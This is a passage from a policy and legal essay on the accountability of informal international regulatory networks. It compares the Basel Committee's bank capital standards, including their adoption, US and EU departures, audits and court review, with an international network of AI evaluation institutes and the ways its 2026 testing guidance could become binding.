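The members of the AI network already serve different publics. CAISI has said that it will advocate for American interests in the network, the EU AI Office works under European legislation, and Kenya's institute has reason to care about languages that the leading developers neglect. Suppose that comments from abroad persuaded members to spend more on tests in Kiswahili, while Congress wanted the American institute to concentrate on cyberattacks. If the institute followed the comments, it would become more responsive to foreign users and less responsive to its own legislature, so a demand for "more accountability" is too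 vague to settle which it should do.

### Is it law?

Doubts about the word "law" began with the field's name, the subject of a 2005 article by Susan Marks that Kingsbury cites on both the power and the problems of the label. A name can make scattered practices, such as posting drafts online or hearing an athlete's appeal, look like evidence of a legal order. Kingsbury also lists as an open question whether the word "global" does more than give huge differences in power a veneer of legitimacy.

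Alexander Somek makes a more technical objection in the 2009 reply that Kingsbury quotes. He argues that scholars describe processes without binding results as if administrative law governed them, when one could equally well call them permissible conduct. For instance, no law forbids a committee from inviting comments on a draft. To show that law requires the committee to invite them, one would have to find an obligation that it would breach by stopping.

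Kuo criticises Kingsbury's attempt to supply that obligation through "publicness", the idea that law must claim to come from the whole society. But no global society exists, and each regulator affects many overlapping groups. On Kuo's reading, Kingsbury avoids this problem by focusing on the bodies that hold power rather than on those groups. Kuo objects that a sense of legal obligation has to grow within a community that shares a history, and that without such a community "publicness" becomes a quality officials can claim for themselves.

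In April 2015, ten years after the founding article, contributors to a symposium in the *International Journal of Constitutional Law* raised similar questions. Edoardo Chiti asked where global administrative law finds its legal grounding, and Mario Savino asked what would follow if it were a normative project, a proposal about how global bodies ought to behave. Kingsbury has since described the original approach as explicitly a normative intervention. Christoph Möllers, another contributor, represents an older view that administration and law are distinct. One version of it holds that a body may do a great deal of administration while law governs only the few rules that set it up. The procedures it shares with other bodies could then be merely principles of good management.

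The best reply to the critics is that they conflate different kinds of law. Dyzenhaus (2008), in *The Concept of Global Administrative Law*, distinguishes the law that gives a body its authority, the law the body makes under its mandate, and the law that governs how it decides. Kingsbury builds on this to argue that rules about how a body decides can be law even if its output is not. For example, a non-binding capital standard could still come from a legally regulated process.

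This helps less with the AI network, which has published almost nothing at any of the three layers for a lawyer to work with.

Kingsbury thinks theory alone cannot settle the argument, because it depends partly on what these bodies and their audiences do. If regulators refuse to adopt a standard whose makers skipped a consultation, the duty to consult has begun to work like law, but if they adopt it anyway, Somek's description fits better. Reformers can leave the question open when they only want a committee to publish its drafts, but they need an answer if the committee stops publishing them and they want to say it has broken a rule.

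### What the critics would do instead

A treaty body with equal membership is the most direct remedy for exclusion. In *The Global Financial Regulatory System and the Rule of Law*, Mengie and Arcuri (2019) point out that no treaty defines a mandate for a global banking regulator. Without formally defined functions, they find it hard to tell who is accountable to whom. Informality also lets states with political and financial power shape the rules in their favour. A treaty could define the mandate and give every member one vote.

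Formal membership in Codex gave developing countries limited influence because they lacked money, expertise and leading positions. A treaty body for AI would need to pay for testing staff and computing power as well as travel to meetings.

States can also strengthen public control without creating a new organisation. Daugirdas cites the International Accounting Standards Board, founded by professional associations from ten countries. More than a hundred countries had adopted its standards by 2010. As adoption spread, critics objected to the Board's lack of non-commercial members, and states gained control over a new board that monitors it. The AI network's governments could set up a similar monitoring board, but if its members came only from the existing network, it would not help anyone outside the network.

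A prior mandate from parliament would address the lack of authorisation. Legislators would vote on what their officials may agree to before negotiations start, then compare the result with the mandate. The timing matters, since the audit of the Basel III negotiations reached Congress far too late to influence them. But officials with fixed instructions have less room to compromise, few legislators know much about model evaluation, and waiting for a vote would slow work on tests that soon go out of date. A broad mandate that set subjects and limits would probably work better than detailed instructions, though it would still give no voice to people in countries without a member institute.

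Sovereigntists favour keeping decisions national for democratic reasons, and this also fits Harlow's preference for diversity. It works best when a decision's effects stay within the country's borders. *International AI Institutions* describes how national measures on AI can spread abroad, for example through American export controls on chips or European rules that companies find convenient to follow everywhere. The affected countries then live with another legislature's decision, as the shrimp exporters did. National control protects self-government most where a country has enough market power to make its choices effective.

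### Countries outside the AI network

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, advocates a more inclusive process. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke argues that companies deploy AI across borders without answering to the people it affects. One example is cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in the Global South because developers trained it on data from rich countries. Oweke considers existing frameworks too narrow, too exclusive or impossible to enforce, and argues that divergent national rules make it harder to say who is responsible when harm crosses a border.

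Oweke wants the UN to coordinate AI governance because it gives all countries, at least in theory, a chance to shape the rules. Member states have called for two new bodies, an independent scientific panel to supply evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to debate policy. The UN could at least broker agreements on AI in areas such as health, warfare and food security, and at most its involvement could lead to enforceable law.

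By this argument, public comment is also an inadequate remedy for the AI network's exclusiveness. Oweke thinks that for most countries the effects of AI depend less on what a model can do in a laboratory than on how institutions use it. The network's best practice document covers automated tests of language models, but a hospital in a country outside the network might need a different kind of test. A consultation on the draft would have let that country's government suggest corrections, while membership might have let it propose a different subject. Lack of interest does not explain India's absence from the network, since India plans its own AI safety institute under guidelines issued in 2025.

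Kenya's small part in the joint exercises suggests that equal membership would not guarantee influence over the tests. A UN scientific panel would also face practical obstacles. *International AI Institutions* reports warnings from several scholars that AI lacks the decades of joint assessment that preceded the UN's climate panel, that scientists agree less about its risks, and that researchers often cannot get the data they need.

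Political support for a strong UN role is also uncertain. Daugirdas reports that China presents itself as a champion of the Global South and promotes global governance that leaves states ample room to set their own policies, while the Trump administration has taken a deregulatory approach. Both positions are compatible with a forum where every country speaks, but they give little reason to expect one with power over the countries that build the models. Oweke leaves open whether the UN can succeed. For now, the UN offers excluded countries a better claim to set the agenda than the AI network does, while the network's leading members have the staff and software to carry out the tests.

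## Does non-binding guidance bind in practice?

Guidance without legal force may still bind governments and firms if they could lose a banking licence, a loan or a contract by ignoring it. If they can ignore it without consequence, the network that issued it has little power to answer for. *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance* (Quaglia, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of compliance: a government writes a standard into its own rules, it enforces those rules, or firms behave as the standard recommends. Most of the evidence from banking concerns the first kind, but the third matters more for the AI network because it addresses its guidance directly to evaluators.

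### How Basel I spread

The 1988 Basel agreement, which over 100 countries adopted, is the best evidence that soft law can bind. Even the countries that wrote it applied it to all their banks, which went beyond its intended scope. Barr and Miller put "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing its adoption because many governments had little choice.

Access to major markets was the most direct pressure. According to Barr and Miller, a country had to meet the Basel standards for its banks to take part in the markets of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan or the European Union. A government outside the Basel Committee could legally refuse the standards, but its banks might then be excluded from those markets. Banks that sought to expand abroad therefore had a reason to support the standards, even if that meant holding more capital.

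The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were a second source of pressure to adopt the Basel standards. They increasingly treated adoption as a sign of sound policy, and their opinion matters most to governments that need to borrow. Members of the World Trade Organization also used the conditions on IMF and World Bank loans to promote financial reforms, including Basel capital rules, in countries seeking help, so for these borrowers the recommendations became loan terms.

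Investors can also put pressure on countries to comply. Quaglia lists investors, financial firms and the financial press among those who informally monitor compliance. A bank from a country with looser rules may have to pay more for funding, because lenders cannot easily tell how well it could absorb losses. This pressure is plausible but harder to verify than a condition in a loan agreement.

The Basel Committee publishes the results of its peer reviews, which cover only its own members. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, reports that national authorities had addressed most of the 98 flaws reviewers found in their versions of Basel III, although some were slow. Publicity among peers therefore seems to help get at least some kinds of error corrected. The European case below suggests that it has been less effective when a legislature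 departs from the standards deliberately.

Basel I probably bound the 100 countries that adopted it less tightly than that number suggests. Barr and Miller note that implementation varied widely, and a government can copy a ratio into its rulebook without enforcing it. Some governments may also have adopted the standard because it was easier than writing their own. The spread of Basel I shows that a text without legal force can become law in much of the world, but it does not show how much of that adoption was due to pressure.

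### The United States and the later accords

The United States is the main counterexample. American regulators were the chief promoters of Basel II, which the Basel Committee completed in 2004. They adopted their own version only in December 2007, after the agreed deadline, and left out or substantially changed important provisions. Quaglia concludes that the country had not, in practice, implemented Basel II when the financial crisis began in 2008.

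The final parts of Basel III have taken even longer. The Basel Committee's oversight body had set 1 January 2023 as the date for implementing them. GAO reports that the US agencies estimated their September 2023 proposal would raise capital requirements for most banking organisations with at least $100 billion in assets. The agencies never finalised it, and in March 2026 they replaced it with new proposals.

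On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026), an article for investors, gives the date as 10 December. The United States therefore still had no final rule in early December, almost four years after the agreed start.

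When the Fed considered the new proposals, Bowman argued that regulators should ask whether a policy is reasonable for American institutions rather than whether it matches the international text (Bowman 2026, *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*). She said she would question whether the United States should take part if the Basel Committee demanded "blind adherence". But she also referred to a US commitment to implement the 2017 agreement and justified the departures from it. One reason she gave was that American law does not let regulators rely on external credit ratings when they set risk weights. She said the most significant departure was to stop banks from using their own models of credit risk, which would give American banks higher capital charges than their foreign competitors.

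A regulator who regarded the standard as mere advice would have little reason to defend each departure from it. The agreement seems to oblige American officials, at least politically, to explain any departure, while leaving them free to make it. This constraint is weaker than the one on a government that needs an IMF loan.

One large jurisdiction's departure can also loosen the standard for others. The American proposals rejected Basel III's "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that this left the EU with difficult decisions. In June 2026 the European Commission said it would delay by three years new rules on capital for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. It wanted to see how the United States and Britain would implement the same standards, according to *EU delays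 bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (Reuters, 2026). In May, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) had reported that the Commission was also planning permanent changes to these rules to keep a level playing field with the United States. The largest markets thus seem to follow a Basel standard partly on condition that their rivals do.

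Most other members have implemented the standards, although late. By the end of September 2025, the revised rules on credit and operational risk and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions. In March 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) reported that about 75% had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly, and that the rest planned to. These percentages count the United States as one jurisdiction, although the rules it has yet to finalise cover banks with more than $20 trillion in assets.

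### Why large jurisdictions depart from standards they helped to write

Powerful countries often fail to comply with a standard even though they can shape it to suit themselves. Quaglia set out to explain why. The EU complied with Basel II but not with core parts of Basel III, while the United States did roughly the reverse. Both have many institutions that can block a rule, so the number of such institutions does not explain the difference. Vagueness does not explain it either, because the accords are long and precise.

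This happens, she argues, because different groups have influence at each stage. Regulators negotiate the standard in Basel, and elected politicians mostly don't get involved. Large international banks take part early and supply technical expertise that the regulators lack. Smaller domestic banks have less access in Basel, but they know their legislators. When the standard reaches the domestic stage and its costs become clear, they ally with politicians and other businesses to delay or change it.

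Basel II fits this account well. Negotiations began in 1999, but Congress did not hold a hearing on them until February 2003. The European Parliament endorsed the proposed rules that year but regretted that they lacked any democratic mandate. Large banks had meanwhile persuaded the regulators to let them use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements. American regulators planned to leave some 7,000 smaller banks under the 1988 rules. The study that led them to postpone the accord suggested that capital requirements would fall by about 15% on average for the large banks, and by more than 26% for half of them.

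Small banks objected that this would give their largest competitors an advantage. Their complaints carried weight because many congressional districts have small banks, while large banks are concentrated in a few states. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another federal regulator, worried about financial stability. Members of both parties sponsored a bill to review the accord. The bill failed, but the regulators delayed their rule and added safeguards against large falls in capital. In Europe, small banks had little reason to resist because the expected changes were smaller and more evenly spread.

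The roles changed with Basel III. Many continental European banks raised money through instruments that combined debt and equity features, and lent heavily to small firms. In Basel they failed to get these instruments recognised as capital or to get lower capital requirements for small-business loans. They then raised the same issues in Brussels, with support from business associations, national governments and members of the European Parliament. The resulting EU law gave them some of what they wanted, including the lower requirements for small-business loans. The Basel Committee's reviewers later judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with core parts of the accord.

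American community banks also won concessions on Basel III, after a petition with more than 14,000 signatures and a letter from over fifty senators. The Basel Committee still rated the United States "largely compliant" in 2014, probably because the Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks, so concessions to small banks did not count heavily against the country. The EU applied its law to banks of every size, which made it harder to help small banks without departing from the standard for large ones.

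Quaglia studied two accords in two jurisdictions, choosing cases where theory would predict compliance. These cases show that departures happen even when compliance is expected, but not how common they are. The most recent American delay also fits her account less well. The 2023 proposal would have mainly burdened large banks, so the banks with the best access in Basel stood to gain from its withdrawal at home.

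A large country has another reason to write standards that it may not follow closely. According to GAO's audit, one of the American negotiators' two main priorities in the final Basel III talks was to bring requirements for foreign banks closer to those American banks already faced. A country with this aim benefits when others adopt the standard, even if it changes few of its own rules.

### When soft law hardens

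The banking record suggests four conditions that make a non-binding text hard to ignore:

- Someone who controls a benefit, such as a loan or entry to a market, makes compliance a condition of receiving it.
- The text is precise enough for an outsider to tell whether someone has followed it.
- Someone checks compliance and publishes the result.
- Those who would lose from the standard cannot easily block or change it at home.

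The first condition probably matters most. Peer review and precise rules did not stop the United States or the EU from departing from the accords, because no outside body controlled anything they badly needed. But a small country whose banks wanted to operate in London needed access that an outside regulator controlled.

Soft law therefore tends to bind outsiders more than those who write it, and even large outsiders may eventually adopt it. In 2006 Barr and Miller listed China and India, which then had no seat on the Basel Committee, among the countries that would not apply Basel II. But the Reserve Bank of India issued guidelines for it in April 2007, and banks there adopted the accord in 2008 and 2009. China later planned to apply it to its large international banks. Governments had the least freedom to refuse if they had no seat and also needed foreign markets or loans. These governments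 had the strongest case for holding the Basel Committee to account, but few ways to do so.

The July 2026 best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science meets few of these conditions so far. It recommends some practices that an outsider could check, such as keeping full logs and testing on questions that the evaluator did not use for tuning. But the network wrote it as advice and set no minimum that an evaluation must meet. The network says that evaluators with limited resources may have to set priorities, but not which practices should come first. Two evaluators could therefore use different parts of the document and both claim to follow it. The network has also not announced any review of whether its members' own institutes follow the guidance.

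If the guidance does become binding in practice, new evaluators will probably be affected first. An established testing organisation can explain why it prefers its own method, much as Bowman defended the American rules, but a new firm bidding for its first contract may have to show that it followed the only text that ten governments have endorsed.

### Routes by which the AI guidance could harden

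#### The EU's code of practice

The only documented link between the network and a regulatory text is a footnote in which the network cites the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The network points out that the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the model did in the test and not a flaw in the test, externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if others can obtain it again. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

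The Code could not have cited the network's document, which appeared a year after the Code's publication in July 2025. However, terms in the Code such as "external validity" need interpretation, and the EU AI Office, which enforces the Act and is a member of the network, could treat the network's advice as evidence of what a valid test involves. A developer with a badly designed test might then face questions under a binding law, even if neither the Act nor the Code named the guidance. This is only a possibility at present. The guidance would also apply to only part of the Code's subject, severe risks, because the network left out several of the tests that bear most directly on them.

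#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois offers a more distant route. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The legislature had to pass the text before the governor signed it, so the law is very unlikely to cite a document that the network completed in July 2026.

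A link could still develop before the first audits, depending largely on what auditors have to examine. If they only compare a developer's conduct with its published policies, they may not need a method for testing models, but if they must judge the quality of the developer's tests, they will need some standard, and the network's document is one candidate. An auditor who feared a lawsuit might prefer a government-backed text to their own method.

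#### Procurement and members' own testing

Procurement could make the guidance binding faster than legislation could. A ministry buying a chatbot could require the seller to supply an evaluation that follows the guidance, which would turn the advice into a contractual duty without a parliamentary vote. The effect would resemble that of an IMF loan condition. This is not yet an established practice, although such a clause could exist unnoticed because governments do not publish all their contracts.

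The network's guidance can also influence developers through tests that its members run. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes voluntary agreements under which the American institute, CAISI, tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for government testing of some frontier models. If CAISI tests models in the way the network recommends, developers will have a reason to prepare for those methods. But they could still decline to take part, and CAISI would probably rely on the American draft guide that the network used as a source.

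#### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop standards, including some for AI. Companies often write such standards into contracts. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, with some exceptions. Only standards from bodies open to all WTO members count for this purpose, and the AI network is not open to all of them. A body such as ISO would have to adopt the network's advice as a standard for it to gain the same weight.

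NIST's "Zero Draft" project is meant to speed up standard-setting. Since NIST's draft guide is already the main source for the network's document, similar advice could reach ISO and IEC directly from the United States. An international standard might then resemble the network's guidance without being based on it. Drafters would have had to move unusually fast for any adopted ISO/IEC standard to draw on the finished document, so influence through international standards is also best treated as a future route.

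#### Governments outside the network

The network says its work should also be useful to businesses and governments outside its membership. Firms may encourage this wider use. The OECD.AI post argues that common evaluations would reduce costs for companies that operate in several countries, even if only some governments make testing compulsory. A government without an AI institute might also find it cheaper to copy the document than to write its own, as some countries may have done with Basel I.

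The pressures to adopt the Basel standards have no clear equivalent for the network's advice on AI. A country does not have to adopt the advice before its companies can sell AI abroad, and the advice is not an established condition of IMF or World Bank lending. If a non-member adopted it, that would therefore be better evidence that the advice was useful than that the country was coerced, unless a large market had begun to demand evaluations in the form the network recommends.

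### What would settle the question

A law, contract or audit standard that names a network's guidance would be the clearest evidence that the guidance binds, but how strongly it binds would depend on the wording. If a regulator lists the guidance only as further reading, evaluators can ignore it. If the regulator accepts only evaluations that follow the guidance, they must comply. A regulator could also presume that an evaluation is sound if it follows the guidance and require anyone who departs from it to explain why.

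If an evaluator lost a contract, or a regulator rejected its test, because the evaluator had departed from the network's document, that would be evidence that the guidance binds in practice. Similar wording in a later law would be much weaker evidence, because the law could have taken the same advice from NIST's guide or another national document that the network cites. The first Illinois audits in 2028 could show outsiders which standards auditors use, if the auditors disclose them.

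## Can courts, legislatures or international law reach an informal network?

Several people can object as an agreement reached in Basel becomes a rule for an American bank. Members of the public can comment on the domestic draft, legislators can hold hearings or order an audit, and a bank can sue. Other governments may be able to complain under international law. Critics of networks doubt all these checks because they think the domestic ones start after officials have settled everything, and that international law does not apply to a body that no treaty created. The banking record largely supports the critics on international law. But the domestic checks have had more effect than they expected, although some came years late.

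### Does comment at home come too late?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires American agencies to use notice and comment when they turn a Basel standard into a regulation. Stewart and Zaring both suspected that this achieves little once an international agreement has been reached. Officials who changed the agreed text at home could lose credibility with their foreign counterparts, which gives them a motive to dismiss inconvenient comments and find reasons for doing so afterwards.

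*The Domestic Implementation of International Regulations* (Feldman 2013) tested this suspicion on the American rules that implemented Basel I and Basel II. For each provision, it compared the accord, the agencies' draft, the comments and the final rule. It excluded provisions on which the agencies and the commenters agreed, because the outcome could not show who had influenced whom. That left 59 provisions in the 2007 rule on Basel II.

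| What the agencies proposed | What commenters wanted | Agencies kept their proposal | Agencies gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Basel | Depart from Basel | 26 | 2 |
| Depart from Basel | Follow Basel | 14 | 17 |

Feldman concludes that the agencies weighed the accord against other considerations and did not simply copy it, since they departed from it in 16 of the 59 cases. The agencies did what commenters asked in 17 of the 31 cases where commenters wanted them to follow Basel, but in only two of the 28 where commenters wanted them to depart from what the negotiators had agreed abroad. Most departures were therefore the agencies' own idea.

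These counts give a minor definition the same weight as a major capital charge. An agency may also have had good reasons for rejecting a comment, so the 26 refusals do not prove that officials had closed minds.

The agencies' stated reasons are better evidence of a problem. When the Federal Reserve wrote its rule for Basel I, bond insurers asked it to recognise their guarantees as well as those of banks. The Fed refused because the accord did not recognise them, without discussing whether the insurers had a point. Feldman calls this a "contentless" reason because it gives the source of a rule but no argument for it. In other cases the agencies cited both the accord and a substantive reason, so outsiders could not tell which had decided the matter.

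Basel I also shows that domestic comment can come early enough to influence an accord. The Basel Committee issued a consultative paper in December 1987 and gave national regulators six months to consult their banks. The Fed published a draft based on that paper in March 1988, four months before the accord was final, and Feldman found that the Committee took some comments on the draft into account in the accord. This process was more open than the closed negotiation Barr and Miller describe. For the last parts of Basel III, by contrast, the American draft appeared more than four years after the Committee had finished.

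Banks complain about this delay too. *What happens in Basel doesn’t stay there* (Carney, 2025) gives the view of the American Bankers Association, where Carney is an executive. Farmers, small businesses, housing groups and utilities objected to the 2023 American proposal, but many such groups had not known about the negotiations in Basel. Carney wants regulators to invite comments before they negotiate and to report regularly to Congress. The association has an obvious interest in lower capital requirements, but it is reasonable to want earlier notice when the other groups found out so late.

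Yet the stage Carney considered too late proved decisive. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the failure of the 2023 proposal to opposition from Congress, the banking industry and governors of the Federal Reserve. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the agencies took comments on the replacement proposal until 18 June 2026 and expected it to reduce capital requirements modestly for large banks.

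This is strong evidence that a Basel agreement does not determine the American rule. It is weaker evidence for the power of public comment, because the opponents included legislators and some of the officials who would have had to approve the rule. The 2023 proposal also differed considerably from the Basel text, so its opponents were partly opposing choices American regulators had made themselves.

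### Had the agencies already decided?

A court might find that regulators who had made commitments abroad had already made up their minds before they asked for public comments. A former deputy chief counsel of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) makes this argument in an *American Banker* opinion article, *New Basel capital plan deal violates the Administrative Procedure Act*. In September 2022 the American agencies publicly reaffirmed their commitment to aligning capital rules with the 2017 Basel agreement. The Basel Committee's governing body had also said that it expected members to implement every element. The former official concludes that the agencies could no longer seriously consider keeping the existing rules and that the consultation was therefore a formality.

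The article relies on cases in which courts objected to agencies that had committed themselves too soon. The closest is *Metcalf v. Daley*, where federal officials signed an agreement with a third party before completing the required review. But the case concerned an environmental assessment of whale hunting by the Makah tribe, not comments on a regulation. The federal appeals court in Washington applied a demanding test to rule-making in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), requiring a clear and convincing showing that an official had an "unalterably closed mind". A press release about aligning with Basel would probably not meet that test.

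The agencies later abandoned the proposal they had supposedly been bound to adopt, which also weakens the argument. The proposal never became a final rule, so a court had nothing to set aside. But the article does identify a real conflict, because a firm promise to foreign regulators makes an international agreement more credible and a later consultation at home less credible.

The former official's claim that the agencies also had no statutory authority to negotiate internationally is too strong. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 directed them to consult foreign supervisors and reach understandings on consistent policies. Bisanz and Taft explain in *US Participation in the Basel Committee and the Issue of Transparency* that the Act never expressly tells the agencies to join the Basel Committee but guarantees the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) equal representation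 there. Congress evidently assumed that the agencies could take part, but it did not approve what they would agree to.

### What Congress's auditors could see

The 1983 Act also lets GAO, Congress's auditor, examine how bank regulators coordinate with foreign authorities. GAO's study of the final Basel III negotiations, which covers January 2011 to January 2019, shows how far that power reaches. The auditors read briefing notes, talking points, emails and presentations from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, and interviewed American officials and the Basel Committee's secretariat. They also analysed the Committee's public record, including its drafts, impact studies and published comments.

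Accountability requires a standard, but the auditors found no leading practices for how an international standard-setter should analyse its proposals. They therefore used GAO's own criteria for good cooperation between agencies and White House guidance on regulatory analysis, which binds neither the Basel Committee nor the American bank regulators.

By these measures, the American officials did well. They took part at every level of the Committee, shared data, considered alternatives and estimated how proposals would affect banks. The study also gives examples of outside comments that changed a standard. In 2014 the Committee proposed to stop using external credit ratings in one method of calculating credit risk, but it restored them largely because of public comments. The final standard also included an alternative for countries such as the United States, whose regulators are not allowed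 to rely on such ratings.

The public version reveals much less about the bargaining than the one that went to Congress, because it omits the American negotiating positions. Readers can learn, for example, that negotiations over the output floor delayed the 2017 agreement by a year, but not what American officials demanded or conceded. Even for the fuller version, the auditors had to reconstruct the international negotiation mainly from one country's files and from interviews.

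The study also revealed meetings that the agencies had not publicised. The Federal Reserve initiated five meetings with the largest American banks between February 2015 and June 2016, partly to encourage them to submit comments. The OCC held more than 20 meetings with banks and industry groups. Bisanz and Taft, partners at Mayer Brown, found no sign of these meetings in the public file for the 2023 proposal. They acknowledge that the agencies arguably did not have to include them, because the meetings took place before the proposal.

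Bisanz and Taft regard the omissions from the audit as a deliberate decision to keep the public from seeing how the standards developed. The agencies might answer that they have to negotiate with the same counterparts again, and that publishing past concessions would weaken their bargaining position. That would justify some secrecy during talks, but it is a weaker argument for withholding positions six years after the talks ended.

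### Hearings and bills

Congress had more influence over Basel II, when it intervened before the agreement was final. At hearings in June 2003, some members were sceptical of the proposed approach, and others introduced a bill to create a panel that would coordinate the American position. According to research by Pierre-Hugues Verdier that Feldman cites, the agencies responded by agreeing to seek public comment before the Committee completed the accord, to study its effect on capital, and to require only large, internationally active banks to use the advanced approach. The early consultation that Barr and Miller praised therefore resulted partly from pressure by legislators.

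Barr and Miller considered hearings a rather weak form of control. The Federal Reserve in effect leads the American delegation, and as an independent agency it does not represent the president. Neither the Treasury nor the State Department has a seat on the Committee. Legislators can summon Fed officials and threaten to change the law, but to influence a negotiation they need to know about it while it is still open.

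Bisanz and Taft count at least six bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 that would have required more disclosure, none of which became law. In March 2025 Senator John Kennedy introduced the Transparency in Banking Act, which would require American banking regulators to publish an annual report on their goals for Basel meetings, the attendees, the options under discussion and the legal authority for applying any new standard. They would also have to inform Congress within 30 days of a significant change in the Basel Committee's plans, including the positions American representatives had taken.

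This would address the main weakness of an audit, which is that it comes late. According to the bill summary site congress.wiki, publishing negotiating positions could reduce candour and weaken American leverage. The site records no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced.

Support for openness about what officials negotiate extends beyond banks and their lawyers to groups that disagree with them about how much capital banks need. In its statement *Federal Reserve Must Explain Its Role in Basel Committee Reducing Capital* (2022), Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, demanded that the Fed explain its part in a decision to lower capital buffers for the largest European banks.

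### Why a non-binding text is hard to challenge in court

Courts normally review decisions that have legal effects and come from bodies within their jurisdiction. A Basel Committee standard has no legal force of its own, and the Committee is not an agency of any country.

#### The United States

The Administrative Procedure Act applies to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to sue the Basel Committee. Challenging what American officials do in the negotiations is also difficult. In *Public Citizen v. US Trade Representative* (1992), a federal appeals court held that taking part in trade talks was not "final agency action", meaning a completed decision that courts can review under the Act. Even if a network had a founding treaty, its decisions might not be enforceable in American courts. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the same court held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the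 ozone layer made after ratification were not enforceable as law in American courts.

A bank therefore usually has to wait for the domestic rule, which may itself be hard to challenge. The Act exempts "foreign affairs functions" from notice and comment, and courts have applied the exemption inconsistently to rules with international origins. In *FDIC v. Bank of Coushatta* (1991), a court refused to review an order that a bank raise more capital, because the 1983 Act gave it no standard for judging the regulator's discretion. The order applied to a single bank, so the decision does not necessarily shield a general rule from review.

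Feldman proposed that courts should examine rules based on international agreements more strictly. An agreement should count as a sufficient reason for a rule only if a statute tells the agency to follow it or the president and Congress have ratified it. The Federal Aviation Administration could still cite international aviation standards, because Congress has told it to act consistently with the country's obligations. Bank regulators have only broad instructions to consult their foreign counterparts, so they would have to defend a Basel provision on its merits and disclose when the agreement had motivated their choice.

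Stricter review would make litigation more expensive, and foreign regulators might hesitate to make concessions if an American court could undo the result. Agencies might also leave Basel out of their explanations, but Feldman answered that a court could ask for the record of the international negotiations if it suspected concealment. No court had applied this stricter review to an internationally agreed rule by 2013.

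In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It is now somewhat easier for a bank to argue that a domestic capital rule exceeds what Congress authorised, but the bank still cannot ask an American court to annul the Basel text.

#### The European Union

EU law starts from a similar rule. The treaties exclude recommendations and opinions from direct challenge, and in *Belgium v Commission* (2018) the Court of Justice refused to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling. However, the Court allowed indirect review in 2021, in a case that the French Banking Federation brought against the French supervisor. It held that nobody could directly seek the annulment of non-binding guidelines from the European Banking Authority, but that a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the Authority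 had exceeded its powers. The Court then examined the guidelines and upheld them.

American courts sometimes review soft law in another way. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), an appeals court set aside environmental guidance because the agency treated it as binding while claiming it was not. Both legal systems can therefore review some non-binding texts, but only those of their own institutions, and a Basel standard comes from neither an American agency nor an EU body.

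The EU also has a check that applies before an international decision is made. When a body set up by an international agreement is about to adopt acts with legal effects, the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must decide the EU's position. In *Germany v Council* (2014), the Court applied this rule to non-binding recommendations from the international wine organisation, which was created by treaty, because EU legislation incorporated them. EU legislation adopts the Basel Committee's bank capital standards in a similar way, but no international agreement set up the Committee, so the rule's wording does not cover it.

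### What international law requires

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations. The articles are not a treaty, but they are the most systematic statement of when an international organisation is responsible for a wrongful act. They define an international organisation as one that was established by a treaty or another instrument governed by international law and has its own international legal personality.

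Legal personality means the capacity to have rights and duties. Without it, a body cannot owe an obligation under international law, so it cannot break one. A government harmed by such a body would have to direct its complaint at the states whose officials took part. The Basel Committee does not have legal personality. Its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), does, but Bisanz and Taft point out that the two are legally separate.

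The Financial Stability Board is a Swiss association with legal personality under the Swiss Civil Code, so it can sign contracts, own property and appear in court in its own name. But this is not personality under international law, and Swiss law governs its articles of association. The FSB therefore probably falls outside the Commission's definition too.

Under Swiss law, a member of an association has a month to challenge in court a resolution that breaks the law or the association's articles, provided the member did not consent to it. Banks, depositors and governments outside the FSB do not have this right, because they are not members. Members will rarely need it, since the FSB decides by consensus and any member that objects can block a decision.

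States remain responsible for their officials' conduct. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ counts as conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function. This includes the conduct of a central banker who is independent of ministers and acts at a meeting in Basel. If several states commit a wrongful act together, a claimant can hold each of them responsible for it.

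Finding a wrongful act is harder. States are responsible only if they break an international obligation, and agreeing on a recommendation seldom breaks one. A breach is more likely when a government applies the recommendation, for example by discriminating against foreign banks in violation of a trade agreement. The network's advice would not excuse that breach.

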